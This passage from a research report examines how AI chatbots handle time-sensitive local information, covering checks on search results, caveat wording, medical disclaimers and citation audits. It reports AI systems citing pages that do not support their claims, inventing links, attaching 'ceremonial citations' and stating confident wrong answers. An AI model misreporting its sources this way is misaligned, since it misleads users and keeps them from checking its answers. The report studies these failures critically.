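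Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3.1 70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly without any document, so it had probably learned about many of the changes, but it switched in only a few of the 50 cases. In a separate test, models sometimes labelled a document as out of date and then followed it anyway. The labels were also unreliable. A Llama model marked all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also marked 39 of the 87 current ones that way.

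Publishers can help by stating when information expires. If a clinic writes "these hours apply until 31 December 2026", a large model can use that date to check whether the hours are current, but "updated March 2026" doesn't show how long they apply. The small models did much worse even with an end date, so a developer who uses one should have ordinary software compare the dates and remove expired pages before passing the rest to the model.

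### A check for each search result

The two studies and the Sully Island cases suggest checking every result in a fixed order before using it.

1. Place. Establish which area the statement covers and whether the user's destination lies inside it. A matching name is not enough.
2. Observation time. Find out when somebody measured or saw the condition. If the page gives only a publication date, treat the observation as at least that old.
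3. Validity period. Look for a stated start and end, and discard the result if the period is over or hasn't begun. If there is no stated end, estimate how long such conditions usually last.
4. Source. Ask whether the person or body behind the page could have known. A utility knows its laboratory results, and a hiker who was there yesterday knows about yesterday's snow.
5. Conflict. Compare the results that remain. If they disagree, find out whether one replaces the other, and if that is unclear, assume for safety that the danger still exists.

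The order matters because comparing dates is useful only between pages about the same place. In the Milford example, suppose the system finds the utility's notice from Tuesday, the newspaper report from Thursday and a forum post from Friday by someone in Delaware who has been drinking the water and feels fine. The newspaper report is about the wrong place. The forum post is recent and about the right place, but its author can't judge from feeling fine whether the water contains bacteria. That leaves the utility's notice, the oldest of the three. It has no end date, but a boil-water notice normally stays in force until the utility lifts it, so the right answer is to keep boiling the water and check with the utility.

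An empty result also needs checking. If the utility's website shows no notice, that suggests there is no problem only if the utility normally posts notices there and the system has seen the current version of the page. A search may find no warning because its index predates the warning.

Software can do much of this, including checking whether a point lies inside an area. The model is more useful for reading, such as working out that "last Thursday" in a report means 29 October. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues tested the whole sequence, so a developer would have to measure whether it reduces errors and how many good results it throws out.

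### Pages without a usable date or place

The check depends on details that many web pages lack. *Coastguard urge check tide times before setting out*, a British government news item, describes four people cut off at Sully Island and gives the date as "Sunday (25 May)", with no year. 25 May was a Sunday in both 2014 and 2025, so a system that took the year from its own clock in the summer of 2025 could have mistaken an old report for a recent one. According to a notice at the top of the page, the item has been withdrawn, some of its advice is out of date, and the contact details are for an office that has closed. If a search tool returns only an extract from further down, the model receives what looks like current official advice.

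Ahmed and colleagues tested how the quality of dates affects a ranking program that favours newer documents. They gave it one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, favouring newer documents reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates it helped little, and with wrong dates the program could put the outdated documents first. Wrong dates are common enough to worry about, since many websites print today's date on every page or update the date whenever somebody corrects a spelling mistake.

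End dates are rarer still, because land managers often close a trail "until further notice" when they don't know how long repairs will take. Notices can be just as vague about location. One page may cover forty trails in a ranger district, or show the closed area only as a picture of a map, which ordinary software can't compare with a user's position. Official alert messages are an exception because they have separate fields for the area and the expiry time.

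When a detail is missing, the system should mark that step of the check as unknown, not as passed. A restaurant's undated opening hours may still be worth giving to the user. But an undated page isn't enough evidence that a causeway is safe, a fire is out or the water is clean, even if it's on an official website.

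## How to word a caveat so that people act on it

Sometimes a system can't find current information, however much it searches. For example, the latest creek report may be from before the last heavy rain. The system then has to tell the user what information is missing. A user who reads only that "conditions may vary" doesn't know what to check, and one who sees the same warning under every reply may stop reading it.

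### Five forms of caveat

| Form | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice under the chat box | "AI can make mistakes." | Nothing, because the notice never changes |
| Standard disclaimer in the reply | "I am not a doctor." | The topic of the question |
| General hedge | "You can probably wade the creek." | A sense of how reliable the answer is |
| Numerical confidence | "I am 80 percent sure." | An estimate that matches how often such answers prove right |
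| Specific caveat | "This report is from 29 October, before Thursday's rain. Call the ranger station before you go." | A record of what it looked up, the observation time and somebody to ask |

The fixed notice and the standard disclaimer are easy to add because they are the same for every answer, but for that reason they can't help a user tell a good answer from a bad one. A hedge or a numerical confidence level can, but only if the system can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Numerical confidence is harder to get right. About 80 of every 100 answers given 80 percent confidence should be correct. To check this, a developer needs many past answers of the same kind and a record of the actual conditions for each, which is hard to collect for trails and creeks.

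A specific caveat depends more on records than on the model's judgement of itself. Ordinary software can log whether a search ran, which page it returned, the date on the page and which steps of the check remained unknown. The model then only has to put these facts into a sentence.

A caveat should be selective, so that readers know which answers to check first. Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong. If every answer has the same caveat, a reader who sees it faces a 10 percent chance of an error, the same as without it. Now suppose the system attaches a caveat to only 200 answers, including 80 of the wrong ones. Of the answers with a caveat, 40 percent are wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of the others (20 of 800). But those 20 wrong answers have no caveat, and a reader may take its absence as a sign that the answer is correct.

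### Whether a model's words of doubt mean anything

A model can write "probably" without any grounds for it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether such words at least have a stable meaning for the model that uses them. Liu and Cohan gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 collections and told them to use at most one expression of doubt per sentence when uncertain.

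To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, the researchers had it answer the same question several more times. Another model judged which of these further replies contradicted the sentence. The confidence is

1 − (contradicting replies / further replies)

If 2 of 10 further replies contradict the sentence, the confidence is 0.8. Liu and Cohan then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given expression, such as "I think". If the expression has a stable meaning, this average should be close to the model's confidence whenever it uses the expression again.

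Within one collection of questions, the average was off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Applying an average from one collection to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who has learned how far to trust a model's "probably" on one subject therefore can't assume the word means the same on another.

The averages for different expressions also lay close together. Most models seemed to rank the expressions consistently across collections, but this was partly because the rankings included sentences with no expression of doubt as a separate category. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when that category was removed. For most of the models, then, a reader can learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from whether the hedge is "likely" or "possibly".

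These results concern a model's consistency with itself, not its accuracy. A model that learned a clinic's old opening hours may give the same hours every time, so this method would assign a confidence near 1 even though the hours are wrong. Consistency is a particularly poor guide to outdated facts, because nothing inside the model changes when the clinic changes its hours. Gao and colleagues did compare stated confidence with correctness, using their county questions, and found practically no relationship for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dated caveat, such as "These hours come from a page dated March 2024", avoids the problem because it is useful to the reader however confident the model is.

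### How medical disclaimers fell from 26.3 to 0.97 percent

The best-known count of caveats concerns medicine. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 questions that people commonly search for online, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. Between 27 February and 12 April 2025, they asked each of 17 language models every question three times through the developers' programming interfaces, then checked the replies for disclaimers with software and by hand.

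The years in their results are the models' release years, since they ran all the tests in early 2025.

| Release year | Models | Average share of replies with a disclaimer | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | GPT-4, 16.5% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.2% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.1% |

The starting figure comes from a single model. Sharma and colleagues also report a statistically significant decline of 8.1 percentage points a year, but they appear to have calculated it from only the four yearly averages. The decline was probably less steady than those averages suggest. If the 2024 figure is a plain average of nine models, Gemini 1.5 Flash alone accounts for 6.4 of its 7.5 percentage points, and the other eight models averaged about 1.3 percent. Most developers had apparently dropped the disclaimers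 by 2024.

The researchers counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to consult a doctor did not count. A reply that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance at once, and added nothing about being an AI, would count as having no disclaimer.

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, rarely gave disclaimers where a mistake could be most dangerous. It included one in 80.7 percent of its replies about mental health, but in only 13.7 percent of those about emergencies and 0.3 percent of those about medication safety.

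Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about 26 percent of mammograms and skin images. A plain average of the four models across the three kinds of image is about 10 percent.

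The count ends with models from early 2025, some of which are no longer in everyday use. OpenAI has since described fewer caveats as an improvement. OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, reflected user feedback. According to the copy of the announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the model "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement which caveats are unnecessary or give a count.

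### Lost protection, or text that people ignored

Sharma and colleagues see the fall as a loss of protection. They argue that as answers become more fluent and authoritative, people may mistake them for advice that a clinician has approved. They want developers to require disclaimers in every medical reply and adapt them to how serious the case is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that an experiment by Metzger and colleagues found that statements about a model's limitations can reduce excessive trust.

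The other interpretation is that developers removed text that hardly anyone read. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) examined this in an exploratory survey of 52 people, who each rated about ten short texts on finance, health or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end in small or bold type or in a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 on average when it was in bold, 3.26 in the banner and 3.23 in small type. These differences were not statistically significant.

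But people who saw no disclaimer at all rated its influence at 3.12. The question therefore can't have measured only the disclaimer's effect, and the survey is weak evidence either way. A sample of 52 could also easily miss a modest effect of placement. Based on participants' written comments, Todkar suggests that a disclaimer may even increase trust by making an AI system seem honest. One participant felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

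Both interpretations may be partly right, because the count combines useful and useless warnings. Losing "I am an AI" from an answer about a sprained ankle probably does little harm, particularly in apps that already show a fixed notice under the chat box. It would be more serious to lose "see a doctor today if you can't put weight on it", but Sharma and colleagues' figures can't show whether that happened. The standard disclaimer is even less useful for local conditions, because someone planning to wade to an island can't learn from "I am not a lifeguard" that the tide time is a week old.

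### How people respond to expressions of doubt

In an early study by Kim and colleagues in 2024, people answered questions after seeing an AI system's answer. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the system when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. This may be because the impersonal version doesn't make clear who is uncertain or whether the uncertainty concerns this answer, but that is only a guess.

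Villavicencio and colleagues then tested how detailed an expression of doubt should be. They recruited 275 people in the United States online and kept the 192 who passed their screening and attention checks. All had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Each participant read prepared answers from GPT-4o mini to eight hard medical questions, four correct and four incorrect. They could open the links in each answer or search Google before giving their own final answer.

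There were four groups of 48. One saw the answers alone. Another also saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The last group saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
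|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less, even though they were also less confident in their own answers. One participant said there was no need to check because the tool had already summarised the key information. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, which was the opposite of the intended effect.

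Language models often report high confidence in wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases in to reflect how current systems behave. The percentages are therefore too unreliable to justify less checking, and displaying them in detail can make it look as if someone has already checked the answer when no one has.

The exact click rates may be unreliable. The paper gives 31.8 percent for the diagram group overall, but 11.8 percent when the AI was right and 20.4 percent when it was wrong, and those two figures can't average to 31.8. The direction of the effect is better supported, because web searches also fell and people in this group reported relying more on the AI. Each display also estimated and drew the uncertainty in its own way, so the diagram itself, rather than its level of detail, may have reduced checking.

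A smaller experiment suggests that a caveat works better when it directs people to a particular check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to review two long AI-written texts of the same kind, such as biographies. They had to make exactly five checks on each text, for example by opening Wikipedia. One text had a label on each sentence showing low, medium or high support. The other came with U-Lens, a tool that listed the most doubtful details in order of priority, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it.

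With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes on average instead of 29. They wasted 0.13 of their five checks on details that turned out to be correct, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged 72.5 percent of the checked items correctly, compared with 62.5 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant. One participant said of the labels, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?"

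The suggested check helped even when people didn't follow it. They took the tool's main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks, and ten of the 18 people said it helped them decide what to ask or look for. But several read the rest of the text less carefully. One said they would never have checked an error in a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. A caveat about snow on a route could similarly make a climber less likely to question the turnaround time in the next line.

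Together, the two experiments favour naming the doubtful fact and a way to check it over giving more detailed scores. The evidence is still thin. Mei and colleagues tested very few people, and neither study included anyone who was at a beach or packing for a trip at the time. Paid participants with search tools on screen may also check more than someone on a phone with a weak signal.

### What developers ask of their models

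Developers decide through training and written rules how often a model uses caveats. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The rules have different ranks. The first version, *Model Spec* (2024), reserved firm rules for high-stakes situations and used default behaviours for many other trade-offs.

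A rule's rank determines how easily it can be overridden. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the ranks in a later version, from February 2025. "Do not lie" was a user-level rule, while "Express uncertainty" and the rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate were guidelines. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, but context alone can be enough to override a guideline. If expressing uncertainty is still a guideline, a model could take a user's earlier request for short replies without any fuss as a reason to leave out the age of a tide table, even though the user didn't intend that.

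The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* said that customisation must never override anything ranked above a guideline. This protected the ban on lying but not necessarily the expression of doubt. In the same passage, OpenAI committed to providing access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own products, among other things. It encouraged other companies that build on its models to follow these principles but did not require them to. A tourist office's chatbot could therefore run on the same model as ChatGPT and give fewer warnings.

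Two updates to OpenAI's model guidelines in 2026 gave more weight to the limits of what a model knows. In August, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, as Releasebot's copy of the release notes shows. The clarification is relevant to a question such as "Now that the boil-water notice is over, can I use the ice maker?", because the notice may still be in effect. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the guidelines around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be open about what they know and do not know.

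Some examples in the October version come close to a specific caveat. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one in which a person wants help comparing job offers. The person mentioned earlier that they wanted predictable hours, and the model may take this into account as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. A system that assumes a user means Milford in Delaware can do the same by naming the state.

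In another example, which thezvi quotes, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an email from an earlier order mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before placing the order, the model is supposed to point out the allergy and ask whether to add a note. This tells the user one fact and where it came from, and gives them one decision to make. A general reminder to check for allergens would leave the user to work all of this out.

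Other changes could leave less room for caveats. The October update removed most of the detailed style guidance, because OpenAI wants the form of a reply to suit each user. On the same day, the company made GPT-6's replies more concise for ChatGPT users who are on the Free or Go plan or not signed in. A concise reply can still include a date and a telephone number, but only if the developer treats them as part of the answer when training the model to be concise.

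Anthropic guides Claude with a written constitution, which in thezvi's view emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies on rules of action. Rules are easier to test. For example, an evaluator can check whether a reply contains an observation date. But a model that has learned to care whether the user gets hurt might do better in situations that no rule covers. The wording of either document is weak evidence of what a chatbot will write, and OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

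### A boil-water answer in three versions

Suppose someone in Milford, Delaware, asks on the evening of Friday 6 November 2026 whether the tap water is safe to drink again. The system has found the water utility's boil-water notice from Tuesday and no later notice on the utility's website. It doesn't know whether new laboratory results have come in.

A reply with a general hedge and a standard disclaimer might read:

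> The boil-water notice in Milford may still be in effect. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please check official sources for the latest information.

Everything in this reply is true, but the reader still doesn't know whether to boil the water tonight. "May still be in effect" would be just as true of a notice from last spring. The reader can't tell that the system has already checked the utility's website, or whether it has the right Milford. To act, they have to find the utility and the notice themselves, so they have gained little by asking.

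A version with numerical confidence might read:

> There is about a 47 percent chance that the boil-water notice is still in force.

The system could have used the formula for how long facts last. If boil-water notices last four days on average (an assumed figure), the chance that one is still in force after three days is exp(−3/4), or 47 percent. That number looks precise, but it leaves out the best evidence, which is that the system looked for a later notice and found none. Finding none makes it more likely that the original notice still applies.

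Giving the probability that a boil-water notice has ended could lead to the wrong decision. A reader may conclude that it has probably ended and drink from the tap. Boiling water takes a few minutes, while contaminated water can make a family ill, so the reader should keep boiling it whether the chance is 20 percent or 80. When the right action is the same over such a wide range, the reply should state the action.

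A version with a specific caveat might read:

> Keep boiling your tap water for a full minute before you drink it, cook with it or brush your teeth. The water utility in Milford, Delaware, issued a boil-water notice on Tuesday 3 November. I checked its website at 6:10 p.m. on Friday 6 November and found no notice ending it, but I don't know whether new test results have come in. To ask whether the notice has ended, call the utility at the number on the notice.

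The instruction comes first because some people read only one sentence. Naming the state lets a reader in Massachusetts notice that the answer is about another town. The date and time of the check show someone who reopens the conversation on Sunday that it is two days old. The caveat expresses doubt in the first person, as did the wording that worked better in Kim and colleagues' study, and the doubt is about one fact that a phone call can settle.

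The advice to boil water for a full minute has no hedge because it is standard at low altitude and changes very slowly, so a model can give it from stored knowledge. If the system added "this may be inaccurate" to the whole reply, the reader might doubt the one part that doesn't depend on today's conditions.

This version is also the longest, at about 80 words. That length is acceptable for someone standing in a kitchen but too long for someone with chest pain, who needs only the instruction to call an ambulance and the number to call. If space is short, the system can cut the reply to the first two sentences and the telephone number.

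The wording also has to match what the system did. If the utility's page failed to load, the reply should read "I couldn't open the utility's website" instead of "I found no notice ending it", because the reader could mistake a failed search for evidence that no such notice exists. A model could get this wrong by using a stock phrase, so the software should give it the lookup result and reject any reply that claims a check not recorded in the log.

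## What a citation must show to be checkable

If a chatbot writes "I checked the utility's website at 6:10 p.m.", the reader has to take its word for it. A citation lets the reader check the claim and see who issued the information. For a local condition, the citation must include the issuing body, the area covered, the observation time and a link to the live page.

### Two citations for the same road closure

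Suppose a landslide blocks a road in Alder County, an invented place. The county's road department inspects the damage at 7:30 a.m. on Thursday 12 November 2026 and posts a closure notice. On Friday afternoon a chatbot reads the notice and answers a driver's question. A complete citation might read:

> County Road 12 is closed between Mill Creek Bridge and Pine Flat campground, according to the Alder County Road Department. The department inspected the road at 7:30 a.m. on Thursday 12 November. I read its notice at 4:05 p.m. on Friday 13 November. You can open the current notice.

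The last sentence is the link. A useless citation for the same closure might read:

> County Road 12 is closed. Source: Alder County.

Its link leads to the county's home page. The table shows what the driver loses.

| Part | Complete citation | Useless citation | What the driver can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | The road department | "Alder County" | Whether the office that closes roads issued the notice |
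| Area covered | From the bridge to the campground | The whole road, apparently | Whether the closure affects their route |
| Observation time | 7:30 a.m. on Thursday | None | Whether the landslide happened this week or last winter |
| Link | The notice itself | The home page | Whether the road has reopened |

The first three parts help even a driver who never opens the link. The link should lead to the live page because the department may reopen the road on Friday evening. A saved copy would show what the chatbot read, but not whether the road is open now.

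It is harder to cite a source for a road being open than for a closure, because road departments rarely publish a page stating that a road is open. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, gives a similar example from news. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A chatbot that finds no closure notice could make the same mistake. It should link to the department's full list of closures, if there is one, and state only that the road wasn't on it at a given time.

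### How a link gets into a reply

In one common design, software gives each retrieved page an ID, the model writes these IDs into its reply, and the software turns them into links. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how AI search systems credit their sources, includes typical instructions that require the model to cite every factual sentence and use only IDs that the search returned.

The model generates a citation's ID the same way it generates any other text, so the ID doesn't guarantee that the sentence came from the page it points to. In a 2026 study summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

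A model can also write a web address from stored knowledge. In the conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, about 5 percent of the addresses that ChatGPT and Claude cited were not among their search results. Most of ChatGPT's addresses worked, and only about 1 percent looked invented. But these links went overwhelmingly to Wikipedia, whose addresses are easy to learn. A model is less likely to know the address of a county's closure notice, which may have been online for only two days.

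In a third design, a separate program compares the finished sentences with a set of pages and attaches the closest matches. Such a link shows that a page resembles the sentence, but not that the model used the page.

A developer can prevent invented links by having the model choose only the notice's ID, while ordinary software fills in the issuing body, the times and the web address from its record of the lookup. The model can still attach a real notice to the wrong sentence.

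### Four ways a citation fails

Sometimes the cited page doesn't support the claim. The toolkit describes a ChatGPT answer stating that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up bird flu prevention zones where people had to keep poultry indoors. It cited a BBC article that didn't contain this claim. At the time, England, Scotland and Wales were all in a prevention zone, but the places ChatGPT named had no order to keep birds indoors. The citation could have led a poultry keeper in Shropshire to trust the wrong rule.

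A claim can also come from a page that the reply doesn't cite, or from the model's training data. Suppose a model gives a clinic's 2024 opening hours from its training data and links to the clinic's home page, which doesn't list any hours. The link makes the old hours look current. The reader can discover the problem only by searching the site and finding no hours listed.

The page may also have changed since the system read it. If the Alder County notice now reads "open", the driver needs to know when the system read it to understand the difference. Without that time, a reader who finds a mismatch can't tell whether the system misread the page or saw an earlier version. Either could explain why, in 2025, ChatGPT told a Swedish-speaking evaluator that Francis was the current pope while citing a page that named his successor, Leo XIV.

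Finally, the cited page may be a copy of an older official notice. A local news site might reprint Thursday's closure notice on Saturday, after the road has reopened. Because the reprint has a newer date and attributes the closure to the road department, a reader could mistake it for the department's latest notice. The system should find and cite the original. If it can't, it should name both the site that reprinted the notice and the department that issued it, because "according to the road department" alone would be misleading.

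Some citations accurately reflect a page that is too old. Copilot cited a 2006 BBC page for its statement that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". If the software had shown the page's date beside the claim, most readers would have noticed the problem without opening the link.

### Cited and uncited claims on four platforms

Amani and colleagues measured how often citations support the text around them. They split replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek into single claims and downloaded the pages each system had found. They then used a language model to check whether any of these pages supported each claim.

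Across the donated conversations and the researchers' own tests, the citation right after a claim supported it 30 to 46 percent of the time. Other citations in the same reply supported many more claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in search results that the reply didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any page.

The researchers also had a model rate each claim's factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for the donated conversations.

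| Platform | Supported by the adjoining citation | By another citation | Only by an uncited search result | By no page found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Scores are safer to compare within a row than between rows, because the researchers used a different judge model for each platform to protect users' privacy. Within each row, claims from uncited pages scored about as well as claims from cited pages, so leaving out the citation does harm mainly by preventing readers from checking the claim. Claims without any support scored lowest on every platform, although the margin of error for Claude is too wide to be sure of the difference. The gap may also be partly an artefact, because a judge that searches the web can more easily confirm claims that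 appear on web pages.

The support figures are uncertain too. The researchers downloaded the pages after the conversations, so a page that had since changed could count as not supporting a claim it once supported. People checked only 30 of the model's judgements. The model agreed with the majority of three annotators 93 percent of the time, but the annotators agreed with each other about whether a page supported a claim only 78 percent of the time, little better than chance given how they distributed their labels.

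Links rarely failed outright. Of the search results that ChatGPT cited, 86 percent opened normally, and the researchers' software couldn't tell whether another 10 percent worked. The software classified failed links as dead if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had a saved copy (1.6 percent) and as invented if it didn't (2.0 percent). But many of the links classified as invented were probably real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them, since a search engine had returned their addresses. A small county's closure notice could easily disappear this way.

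Cited pages also tended to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole. The ranking Amani and colleagues used measures popularity, though they describe these sites as more authoritative. For a road closure, a well-known travel site is less authoritative than a road department's website, even if few people visit it.

### Audits of news answers

An earlier test, the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), found many more broken links. It took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

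The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. Across Grok 3's 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies. Some tools also linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals.

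The test provides little evidence about current tools because the researchers ran each query only once and tracing an excerpt to its source is an unusual task. For the same reasons, it is hard to tell how much of the difference from Amani and colleagues' results is real improvement.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a larger audit that used questions people actually ask. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 replies that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025. The most common fault was a significant sourcing problem, which they found in 31 percent of the replies. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, and 15 percent for both Copilot and Perplexity.

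Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its replies. It often attributed claims to a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster's content. The test may have encouraged this, since every question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. The journalists were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, so they knew the material well but had an interest in the result.

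The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that suggest thorough research but don't support the claims. Long lists of links can have the same effect. Perplexity added 19 links to an answer about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them in the text.

A more recent audit suggests that answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. The AI start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches on behalf of the New York Times, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The share of AI-written summaries that were correct rose from 85 percent with Gemini 2 to 91 percent with Gemini 3. But the share of correct summaries that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. These figures imply that the share of all summaries that were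 both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to 40 percent.

Google says the study has "serious holes". According to Search Engine Land, the questions came from SimpleQA, a standard test of factual accuracy, so the results may not apply to everyday searches. One possible explanation for the trend is that the newer model has more facts stored from training and adds them to what it finds. That does little harm for a historical date, but for a road or a clinic, it would place information from training next to a link that makes it look current.

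Audits can seem to disagree because some count claims with insufficient support and others count replies that contain at least one such claim. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which about 11 percent of 98,020 individual claims had insufficient support. If each reply contained five claims, each with an independent 11 percent chance of insufficient support, about 44 percent of replies would contain at least one such claim.

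### Medical citations

Medical papers have permanent identifiers, so software can easily check whether a cited paper exists, but that check doesn't show whether the paper supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions for AI systems, nearly all the citations from the audited models led to real papers. A judge model then rated 4,649 of these citations from three models. It classed 37.4 percent as fully supporting the claim, 46.7 percent as partly supporting it, and 15.9 percent as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 percent.

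Answers to unsolved research questions are harder to support than answers to most patients' questions, so these rates may not apply to patients' questions. The audit also found no detectable relationship between a wrong citation and whether the rest of the answer had support, so a patient can't judge the rest of the advice by checking one citation.

A citation for health advice must show the area and date the advice applies to, just as a citation for a road closure must. In the BBC's bird flu test, Gemini gave a British user 20 sources, many of them pages from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The toolkit points out that one page would have covered the main symptoms, and that a page from Britain's National Health Service would have suited the user better.

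### Whether readers open the links

A citation protects readers far better if they open the link. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the paid participants who saw plain answers opened a link 55.7 percent of the time. Someone checking a road before leaving home will probably open links less often.

Publishers' traffic figures are only indirect evidence of how often people click links. The EBU reports that the Financial Times's visits from search fell by 25 to 30 percent, and the Tow Center reports that Perplexity sent 146,000 visits to the New York Times in one month. Neither figure is a click rate, because neither counts the people who saw a link and did not click it.

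Citations can affect trust even when nobody opens them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, cites earlier work in which more citations made answers seem more credible, whether or not the sources supported them. So the 19 links about the earthquake could have made the answer more convincing without adding evidence.

A bad citation may also damage trust in the source. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42 percent of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Survey answers may not match behavior, but if the same applies to public offices, a chatbot that wrongly cites a road department could make drivers less likely to believe the department's next closure notice.

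### Links that nobody checks

One can object that links lend authority to text that nobody has checked, so that a wrong answer does more harm with a link than without one. Whether this is true depends on how many people check. Let a be the share of readers who would act on a wrong answer without a link, b the share who would believe it with a link, and k the share of those believers who open the link and notice the mistake. The link reduces harm if

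b × (1 − k) < a

Suppose that 40 percent of readers would act on a wrong answer without a link, and 50 percent would believe it with one. The link then helps only if more than 20 percent of the believers open it and notice the mistake. If only 5 percent do, 47.5 percent of readers still act on the wrong answer, more than would have without the link.

Without links, no one can check an AI system's answer. The Tow Center, the EBU, and Amani and colleagues all found errors by following links, and developers can use these findings to correct their systems. Links also help when the answer is right, because a driver who can confirm a road closure is more likely to turn back.

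The objection is strong against long lists of links and links to home pages, which add credibility but make mistakes hard to notice, and much weaker against a complete citation. A driver planning a trip in another county who reads "Alder County" in the citation can notice the mistake without opening the link, and this counts towards k just as a click does.

The developer can also have a second model compare each claim with the retrieved text before the reader sees the reply, and have the software remove any link that does not support its claim. If the claim stays in the reply, the system should state that it comes from stored knowledge and has no current source. The system should leave out an unsupported claim that a road is open or water is safe. The second model will make mistakes too, so the software should show the supporting sentence from the notice next to the link, so that a reader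 can compare it with the claim in a few seconds.

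## Referring people to official sources and human help

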